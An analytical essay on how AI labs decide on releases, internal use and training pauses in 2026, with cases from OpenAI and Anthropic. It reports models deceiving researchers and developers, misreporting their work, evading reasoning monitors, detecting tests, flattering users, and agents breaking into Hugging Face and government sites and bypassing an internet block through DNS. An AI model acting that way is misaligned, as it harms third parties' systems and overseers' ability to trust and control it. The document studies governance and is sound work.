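OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer hosting it.

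OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. (It had slowed the work in August, when it could not yet rule this out, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.)

The evidence on safeguards covered misuse by customers and unauthorized actions by the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard or impossible tasks that they could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

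Outsiders can see this evidence but not how anyone used it. OpenAI writes that "we" made the judgments, so its account doesn't show what the advisory group recommended or whether Sam Altman followed the advice. The company documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It promises to tell the public why it released a model, but not what the group recommended. The public therefore might not be able to tell if the group opposed a release.

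On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. The two sets of tests used different scenarios, and Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the institute's findings don't prove that OpenAI should have held the model back. But whoever approved the launch may well have lacked evidence against it.

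### The matching steps at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, staff wrote a capability report and, if necessary, a safeguards report. OpenAI acknowledges that these reports parallel its own. Experts inside and outside the company commented, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer had a formal share in the decision, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. Anthropic still has the officer, but it can now release a model between two of its periodic risk reports.

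Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, staff drew up a response plan when a model reached an early-warning level, called an alert threshold. Three councils might approve the plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model at a dangerous level also needed a safety case, a structured argument that it was safe enough to release. The framework did not specify which of the councils had to agree, and the Future of Life Institute could not determine this from the 2026 version either.

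| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (2024 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability and safeguards reports, with comments from experts | Test results, a response plan and a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more councils |
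| Who can be overruled | The advisory group, by the chief executive; the chief executive, by the board | The experts who comment, by the two deciders; the deciders, by the board | Unclear |
| What the lab records | The group's decision and reasoning, internally; test results and reasons for release, publicly | Reports to the board and trust; public summaries | Model cards, which summarize test results |

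On paper, Anthropic's policy made it hardest for a chief executive to approve a release alone. But it did not cover disagreements between the two deciders, and an officer who expects to be overruled might not object.

### How the path breaks

OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, appoints the advisory group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, so someone who opposes several launches may reasonably worry about not being reappointed. Anthropic had a different version of this problem after October 2024, when it made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer as well. He then both helped lead the research and judged whether its results were safe. Insiders like Kaplan understand the models and can get an executive's attention, and nothing public shows that he or OpenAI's group softened a finding. But under both arrangements, people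 have to be tough on colleagues whose goodwill they need.

A fixed launch date adds to this pressure. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that the company had fit its tests for the most severe risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

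More time for testing might not have changed the result. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o no higher than "medium" in any of its risk categories, and its rules allowed release at that level. The bigger problem is that if a bad result had arrived on the last day, the testers would have had to ask to cancel a public event based on a week's work.

GPT-4o also provides the clearest example of a lab expecting too much proof from people who object to a release. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to the model that did well in automated tests and was liked by users in a trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no measurements to support their concern. OpenAI released the update, found that it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged that releasing it had been the wrong call, and promised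 to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when it couldn't measure them well.

A simple calculation shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose a month's delay costs $C$ and removes the risk of a disaster that would cost $H$. If $p$ is the probability of the disaster, delay is the better choice on average whenever $pH > C$, so the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{H}.$$

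OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If $H$ is $200 billion and $C$ is $1 billion, an invented figure, the break-even probability $p^*$ is 0.5%. A committee that expects objectors to show that disaster is more likely than not would be requiring a probability above 50%, which is 100 times too high. The company also has less incentive than society to prevent the damage. If it would bear only a tenth of the damage, its private break-even probability is 5%.

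OpenAI withholds a High-level model until its safeguards are good enough, which rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about its legal obligations, confirms that the company has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. But the advisory group must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so a member who wants to stop a launch has to justify the disruption as well.

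A committee can block a release only if the company consults it. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the test, then confirmed that it had.

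OpenAI's directors learned of the safety breach by accident, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting and asked whether they knew about it. Hagey also reports that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found that the joint board had approved only one. The test was small and nobody has linked it to any harm, but the directors couldn't have reversed a decision they didn't know about.

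OpenAI's current framework explicitly allows its leaders to decide without the advisory group, so that the group cannot "filibuster." This is a legitimate concern, since a stubborn or overworked group could otherwise block every product indefinitely. But the rule also lets a launch go ahead if the group is late. OpenAI could prevent endless delay just as well by giving the group a deadline and making the launch wait until then.

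### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, and the company confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the release because the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions.

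The concern came from OpenAI's own internal tests. Gangwar (2026), summarizing the *Journal*'s report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to deceive the company's researchers. The press accounts don't name who first raised the problem or who made the decision. Jain explained the decision publicly, but under the framework it belonged to Altman or his delegate. The advisory group may have recommended it, the board's safety committee may have insisted on it, or everyone may have agreed at once.

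It isn't clear which rule the model failed, either. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for deception. Deception matters indirectly, because a lab that relies on a model's good behaviour as a safeguard has to show that the model has few signs of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed on that point, or OpenAI may have applied a separate standard for launches. Jain's reported comments included no score or cutoff, so outsiders can't tell whether the company chose the cutoff before it saw the results.

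The decision hurt OpenAI in some ways. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that it came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI had hurried its tests to meet a release date in 2024, but this time it gave up the date and the chance to make an impressive announcement to developers.

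In other ways it was an easy case. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and even a company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might have withheld it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, only 50 days after the cancellation.

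The results for GPT-6 Astra's successor make it harder to work out what standard OpenAI applied for release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's published findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have required a new model to behave roughly as well as the one already on sale. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects models to become better at recognizing tests and the challenges to get harder.

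Labs rarely cancel a model. More often they fix the problem and carry on, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. This is how a release process should work, although four days would have left little time to act on a serious surprise.

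Jackson believes that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1, but that companies shouldn't be the ones to decide whether a model is released, because they face commercial pressure. The cancellation is evidence that a company can sometimes resist that pressure. It doesn't show how often companies give in, because a lab that finds a similar problem and releases the model anyway has no reason to announce it.

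### Models that stay inside the company

Even a release procedure that works perfectly can come too late, because a model can cause harm before its release. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. No customer was involved and there was no launch to approve. OpenAI had safeguards in place for customers at the time but was not using them on its own experiments. It later ran tests with those safeguards and believes they would have prevented the incident.

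Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research had warned about this gap in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They argue that a misaligned model with access to a company's valuable systems could do damage before anyone outside knew the model existed, and that a lab could gain an enormous advantage without any public sign. They point out that governments already regulate other dangerous things, such as pathogens, before anyone sells them.

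Many of the rules for AI start at release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and it defines deployment as making the model available to third parties. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also uneven:

- At the High level for biological weapons, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment.
- At the High level for cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment.
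- At the High level for AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

The last rule seems too weak because a model that speeds up AI research has its main effect inside the lab, while security controls mostly protect against theft. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI released, and the company went beyond its written minimum by adding monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for this but doubts that the measures would be enough when it mattered most.

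Stix and colleagues want safety frameworks to cover internal use explicitly. Under their proposal, a lab would write down who may use a new model and for what. It would create a team to manage internal deployment and a separate board to oversee it. The lab would also share key information with government and plan with officials for emergencies.

Labs have since adopted parts of this. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic also limits internal use by waiting 14 days before a new model can help improve later ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the next day, treats internal use as a separate stage. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their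 alignment before employees use them more widely, and monitors them closely afterwards.

Legal coverage of internal models is narrower. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to them only "in some cases", to address the risk that a model gets around oversight. This follows Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to address that risk and to send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state.

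These changes improve the safeguards more than they improve how the decision is made. A launch has a date, a system card and customers who can complain, whereas internal use tends to spread gradually from one research team to another until half the company depends on the model. A lab could create a decision point by requiring a signature before more than, say, 50 employees use a new model, or before the model can change the code that trains its successor. Computer permissions could enforce these limits, so the lab wouldn't have to rely on someone noticing that an experiment had become a deployment.

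### Independent review inside the lab

Experts broadly agree on what labs should do before a release. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a list of 50 possible safety practices to 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports that respondents on average agreed with all 50. Ninety-eight percent agreed at least somewhat that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of models, restrict how people use them, and have testers attack them.

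The sample was small and the researchers chose it themselves. However, the response rate can't account for the strongest results, because about 54% of the experts would still have been in favour if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed. A more serious limitation is that respondents could agree without giving anything up. They weren't asked whether a lab should assess risks if doing so meant falling two months behind a competitor. Respondents from the labs agreed with the statements more than the others did, yet their employers have had trouble following some of them.

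In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett also proposes a way to organize the work, adapted from a model common in banking. The first line is the researchers and product teams who create a risk and have to manage it day to day. The second line is specialists in risk, safety and compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board. Schuett thinks this could expose risks that no team covers, but he warns against overstating its effects.

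At OpenAI, the safety staff and the advisory group resemble the second line, but the company's published frameworks don't describe a third. The Frontier Governance Framework's chapter on responsibility assigns legal compliance to two corporate entities, one American and one Irish. For other responsibilities, it refers readers to steps described earlier in the document.

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett says the auditors would be independent of senior management, test whether the lab's risk procedures work, give directors accurate information, and be available to whistleblowers. In the India case, such a team might have told the board about the missing approval before an employee did so in a hallway.

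Auditors would need the right starting point, though. Suppose a lab puts models into use 40 times a year and skips its committee on three of those occasions. If auditors check ten at random, the chance that they catch at least one is

$$1 - \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{40 \times 39 \times 38} \approx 0.59.$$

If reviewers pick ten launches from the committee's minutes, they can't find one that skipped the committee, because it won't be in the minutes. They should start from the logs that show which models are running and who is using them, then ask to see each model's approval.

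Schuett says that audits create friction and cost money, that they depend on auditors who are able and willing to find fault, and that there is little empirical evidence that they deliver the benefits he describes. In 2013, after the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that at banks the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security." It found that they had blurred responsibility and diluted accountability, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

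The main objection to adding more layers of review is that each reviewer can assume another will catch the problem. Suppose one attentive reviewer catches 70% of dangerous releases. Three equally attentive reviewers, working independently, would catch $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97%. But if each relaxes because of the other two and catches only 30%, together they catch $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, which is less than one attentive reviewer would catch alone. With these numbers, three reviewers are better than one only if each still catches more than about a third of dangerous releases.

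The objection is a good reason not to have three committees decide the same question. It is weaker against internal audit, because auditors who review a decision a month later don't relieve anyone of making it. A lab could still have one named person who can refuse a release, with the safety team supplying the evidence and auditors checking afterwards whether it was complete and whether anyone launched without asking. OpenAI already has most of the staff for this. It would need to let the safety lead's refusal stand unless the board overturns it, instead of leaving the final decision to the executive who wants the launch.

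## What it takes to pause training

A pause halts some or all work on a more capable model until the lab meets a stated safety condition. It disrupts the plans of everyone who was going to do that work, whereas a lab that withholds a finished model gives up one product and its researchers can go on building the next.

### Why companies find it hard to stop

Raymond Arnold's plan for bootstrapped alignment requires a company to pause indefinitely whenever the next model would be too dangerous. In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, he gives several reasons a company might fail to do so.

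Before a lab can pause training, people have to notice the danger. Arnold expects the signs to be subtle, and thinks they are especially hard to notice when doing so means abandoning a major plan. A researcher who finds a model behaving oddly a week before a big training run has a strong incentive to look for a harmless explanation.

Projects also have momentum, and managers have to decide what everybody will do once the work stops. Arnold describes three bad options from his experience as a manager. Managers can tell people to do nothing, which is demotivating. They can let people find their own work, but some may go on making models more capable without supervision. Or they can think up new tasks, which takes time they need for thinking about the dangerous model.

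Employees may fear losing their jobs if training pauses, and worried staff make it harder to prepare for a pause. Even if managers have a good plan for their staff, it won't reassure anyone who hasn't heard it. Arnold has often seen managers put off a decision they knew was right because the conversations about it were tense.

Finally, researchers who disagree with a pause can quit and do the same work somewhere less careful. The pause would then slow the lab and help a rival. This is why Arnold wants capabilities researchers to believe in the danger, not just follow instructions.

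### Accelerating now and pausing later

A lab might hope to put all this off by working fast while its models are fairly safe and stopping once they become dangerous. Arnold, who lists this among his disagreements with people at the labs, doubts it can work without an explicit plan for stopping that employees understand and accept.

His reasons suggest that acceleration makes the later pause harder. A lab that grows quickly has more people to redirect, more customers waiting for the next model, and more researchers who joined because they like working fast. If staff first hear of the plan to pause on the day it takes effect, managers have to explain the danger, find everyone something to do and calm fears of layoffs in the same week. A lab that explains the plan during hiring will also lose some people, but earlier, when they know less that a competitor could use.

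In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how quickly they could overturn a poorly explained decision, although it concerned the chief executive rather than training. There were hardly any pauses at AI labs to learn from when Arnold wrote, but there were several in 2026.

### OpenAI's two halts

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

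On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, announced stricter security controls and a pause in any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Axios suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing down one of its own models because of cyber risks.

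On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and product work also continued. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, Sam Altman still expected to launch a new model soon and said the pause would affect later releases.

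The largest run resumed on 28 August, ten days after that announcement. OpenAI says it had put new safety and security requirements in place by then. According to Nolan, OpenAI later told reporters that on the same date it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. This was probably the same run.

OpenAI's safety framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. August was the first test of this requirement. OpenAI did well to act within a day, without waiting for proof. But it stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security standard, and it restarted the large run four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards by then, so it had no reason to wait. But it had also said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before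 going ahead with this run, and it named no test or score that would count. Outsiders therefore can't tell what it learned in those ten days.

OpenAI's new monitoring system has a much clearer stopping rule, though it applies to single activities instead of whole training programmes. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording leaves it to the teams. Both versions rightly make a pause the default if the teams are still unsure after 30 minutes.

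OpenAI began another halt around 20 September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts it as the company's second pause in three months. This time OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September, with training still paused, it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, reports that Altman found the company's review slower than he would have liked.

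Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. It says that experimental models had got around a block on internet access through a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, when it said that it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training. People outside the company could therefore have thought for three weeks after the restart that training was still paused.

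### Anthropic's halts and its delay

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted some training too. During tests earlier in the year, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards in these tests.

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that for several weeks the company switched off the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for unreleased models. It also halted outside cyber tests of those models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them or update the monitoring. Gizmodo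 notes that Anthropic gave no date for restarting the outside tests.

Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Outsiders therefore had little reason to suspect that it had stopped anything until it told them.

The company had already found work for people whose projects it had interrupted. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Mills and Sabin report that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old role. People therefore knew they had a job to return to and what they had to do first. This is very close to what Arnold recommends, and OpenAI hasn't described anything like it.

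On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it started, though no incident had prompted the delay. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models) to safety and security work (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Customers can still use the current models. The delay covers the pretraining of one model, not all of Anthropic's research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026).

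Amodei's other measure is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The two-week wait probably slows Anthropic only a little, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them 20% faster (an invented figure). In 14 days with the old model, they would do the work that takes $14/1.2 \approx 11.7$ days with the new one, so they would lose a little over two days per generation. The wait is useful mainly because it gives staff time to find problems before a new model starts shaping its successor.

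### The slowdowns compared

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August; Astra work below the new security standard | Training of the most advanced models, for 11 days | Riskier training environments for several weeks; outside cyber tests; in-house tests, briefly | Pretraining of the next model for at least six weeks; use of new frontier models in capabilities research for 14 days |
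| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, products | Sales of existing models | Lower-risk training, sales of existing models | Other research and development, sales of existing models |
| Who decided | No named person; the company says "we" | No named person | No named person | No named person; Amodei announced it |
| What ends it | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | Manual review or updated monitoring | Satisfaction with safety progress; for the wait, the calendar |
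| Cost | "Great cost", without a figure, and delays to research | No figure | No figure; some product work delayed | No figure; six weeks or more, and the previous work of over 100 staff |
| Can outsiders verify it? | Outside groups studied the Hugging Face incident, not the halt | No; the public learned of the restart three weeks late | No; the company disclosed the halt after most training had resumed | Perhaps, through evaluators working inside the company |

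The row on who decided is the least informative. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their new safeguards in some detail, but an employee who wanted another pause couldn't learn from these announcements whom to convince.

The costs are hard to compare because neither company has published a total. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that excludes the cost of delayed research. The new safeguards may reduce the company's output more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. With a fixed computing budget, the company would get about 17% less of that work done while the monitoring lasts, whereas a two-week halt takes up only about 4% of a year.

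### How much a short pause shows

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, sees the August halt as a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summarizes her view that slowing down should mean labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. By that criterion, a short halt is enough if it lasts until the safeguards are ready.

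The halts show that labs will stop some work even while their rivals keep going, contrary to what the strongest pessimists might have expected. OpenAI paused in August even though it was behind Anthropic commercially. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up from $5.7 billion in the first quarter, while Anthropic's was over $11.5 billion. 刘 reports that some OpenAI investors were disappointed. Anthropic's November delay is also impressive because it didn't follow an accident. Anthropic acted "before there's any absurd loss of control events", as Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, had urged labs in September to do next time.

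But these slowdowns mostly didn't involve the difficulties on Arnold's list. The danger signs in July were obvious because the models had broken into other organizations' computers. Before that, Anthropic had failed to detect in its own audits how badly its models could behave. The best evidence that a lab can notice a danger in time is OpenAI's finding about Astra, which came from a planned test.

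Security work was also unusually well suited to staff who would otherwise have been idle, because there was plenty of it, it was urgent, and it helped the companies get back to training. But during an indefinite pause, a lab might run out of useful security work long before it found a way to align the next model.

The halts also did not test whether capabilities researchers would leave, because a researcher has little reason to change jobs over a two-week halt. Jacob Coxon, the training researcher who resigned in September, left because he thought the labs were moving too fast.

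Staff in 2026 were also unusually willing to slow down, and many had signed the July letter in favour of a coordinated slowdown. Their willingness fits Arnold's claim that a pause needs employees who already accept it, but it makes 2026 a poor guide to what would happen in a company whose staff did not accept a pause.

A shortage of computing power could also make a halt easier, because the company can use some of the computers that a pause frees up. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that on 11 September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Nothing suggests that this shortage caused the halt later that month.

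A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence from a short pause is. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab could sustain an indefinite pause. A lab of that kind would have a 90% chance of making a short one under the conditions of 2026, and a lab that couldn't sustain an indefinite pause would still have a 60% chance, because a short one is cheap and popular. (All these figures are invented.) After seeing a short pause, the probability should rise to

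$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27.$$

If the lab instead gave up first place for safety, the two chances might be 50% and 5%, and the same calculation would give about 71%. A pause is stronger evidence when it requires the lab to give up more than a lab with ordinary motives would accept.

Amodei argues that his six-week delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, particularly since the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Ortutay reports. At that pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve did before. But by the same estimate, the delay looks too small to slow AI down much. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a year at the new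 pace would still bring $2 \times 46/52 \approx 1.8$ times as much progress as a year at the old one.

Some observers doubt that the pauses are real. Chinese internet users quoted by 刘 wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on LessWrong, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

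A natural gap between pretraining runs seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't lead a company to take staff off reinforcement learning and inference as well. Another reader replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, somebody would probably blow the whistle. A third, Afterimage, expected Anthropic to be honest because lying would lose it a lot of trust for a small gain, except perhaps in the last few months before superintelligence. If that exception is right, concern for reputation will do the least to protect the public in those months, when a pause matters most.

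Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomes the halts but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down." I think this is the fairest criticism of the halts.

Both companies chose when to stop, what would count as ready and when to tell the public. A lab that controls all three can end a pause as soon as it becomes painful.

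### Amodei's case against a full stop

Amodei thinks a complete halt to AI development is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop."

His first reason is a stronger argument against a long pause than a short one. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. American labs could all pause for a few months and probably stay ahead, but an indefinite pause would need China's agreement.

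The second reason depends on how much the delay reduces risk. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would lose at most about 60 million lives. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, before counting future generations. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. On these numbers, a year's delay would be worth it if it removed about a tenth of that risk, but it is uncertain whether it would.

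Amodei's third reason comes with a promise to stop, but the condition is very weak, because someone can believe that AI can be built safely and still think the next model has a substantial chance of causing a disaster. The promise also relies on Anthropic's leaders noticing that their founding belief is wrong, and Arnold thinks people miss inconvenient facts of this kind. A more useful promise would name the evidence that would change their minds and someone other than Amodei to judge it.

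Critics who work at the company or recently left it dispute the argument about rivals. Samuel Marks, who doubts that anyone can yet align these systems reliably, wrote that companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Nolan also quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, it matters much less which company builds it first.

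RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, defends Amodei's position with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when another lab does, then stopping alone would be a bad bet.

This comparison leaves out two possibilities. Anthropic might keep going and still lose the race, and its decision to stop might persuade others to stop too. Let $w$ be the chance that Anthropic comes first if it continues, and $q$ the chance that the others follow if it stops. Suppose a joint stop would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, another invented figure. Continuing then gives $0.6 + 0.2w$ and stopping gives $0.6 + 0.35q$, so stopping is better when

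$$q > \frac{0.2}{0.35}\,w \approx 0.57w.$$

If Anthropic is certain to win by continuing, it should stop only if the other labs have at least a 57% chance of following. That threshold falls to 29% if Anthropic has an even chance of winning. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff at a September meeting about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, so the chance that OpenAI would follow isn't negligible. But he seems to have expected agreement to be difficult, and OpenAI is only one of the labs that would have to stop.

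## Staff and computing power for safety work

A pause gives a lab time for safety work, but that time is useful only if the lab has the staff and computing power to do the work. Capabilities and product teams want the same engineers and chips, so someone has to divide them.

### What safety work uses

| Resource | What safety teams need it for | How labs ration it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Designing tests, studying how models reach their answers, inventing safer training methods | Hiring budgets, and pay that competes with capabilities teams looking for the same skills |
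| Engineers | Building monitors, secure systems and the software that runs experiments | Managers assign them to projects, and product launches have dates while safety projects often don't |
| Managers | Defending the team's budget and deciding which alarms matter | Few people have both the technical knowledge and enough standing with executives |
| Computing power | Training experimental models, running tests, monitoring other models | Periodic budgets, with requests for extra capacity in between |
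| The newest models | Finding dangers that weaker models don't have | Access permissions, which tighten as models become more dangerous |

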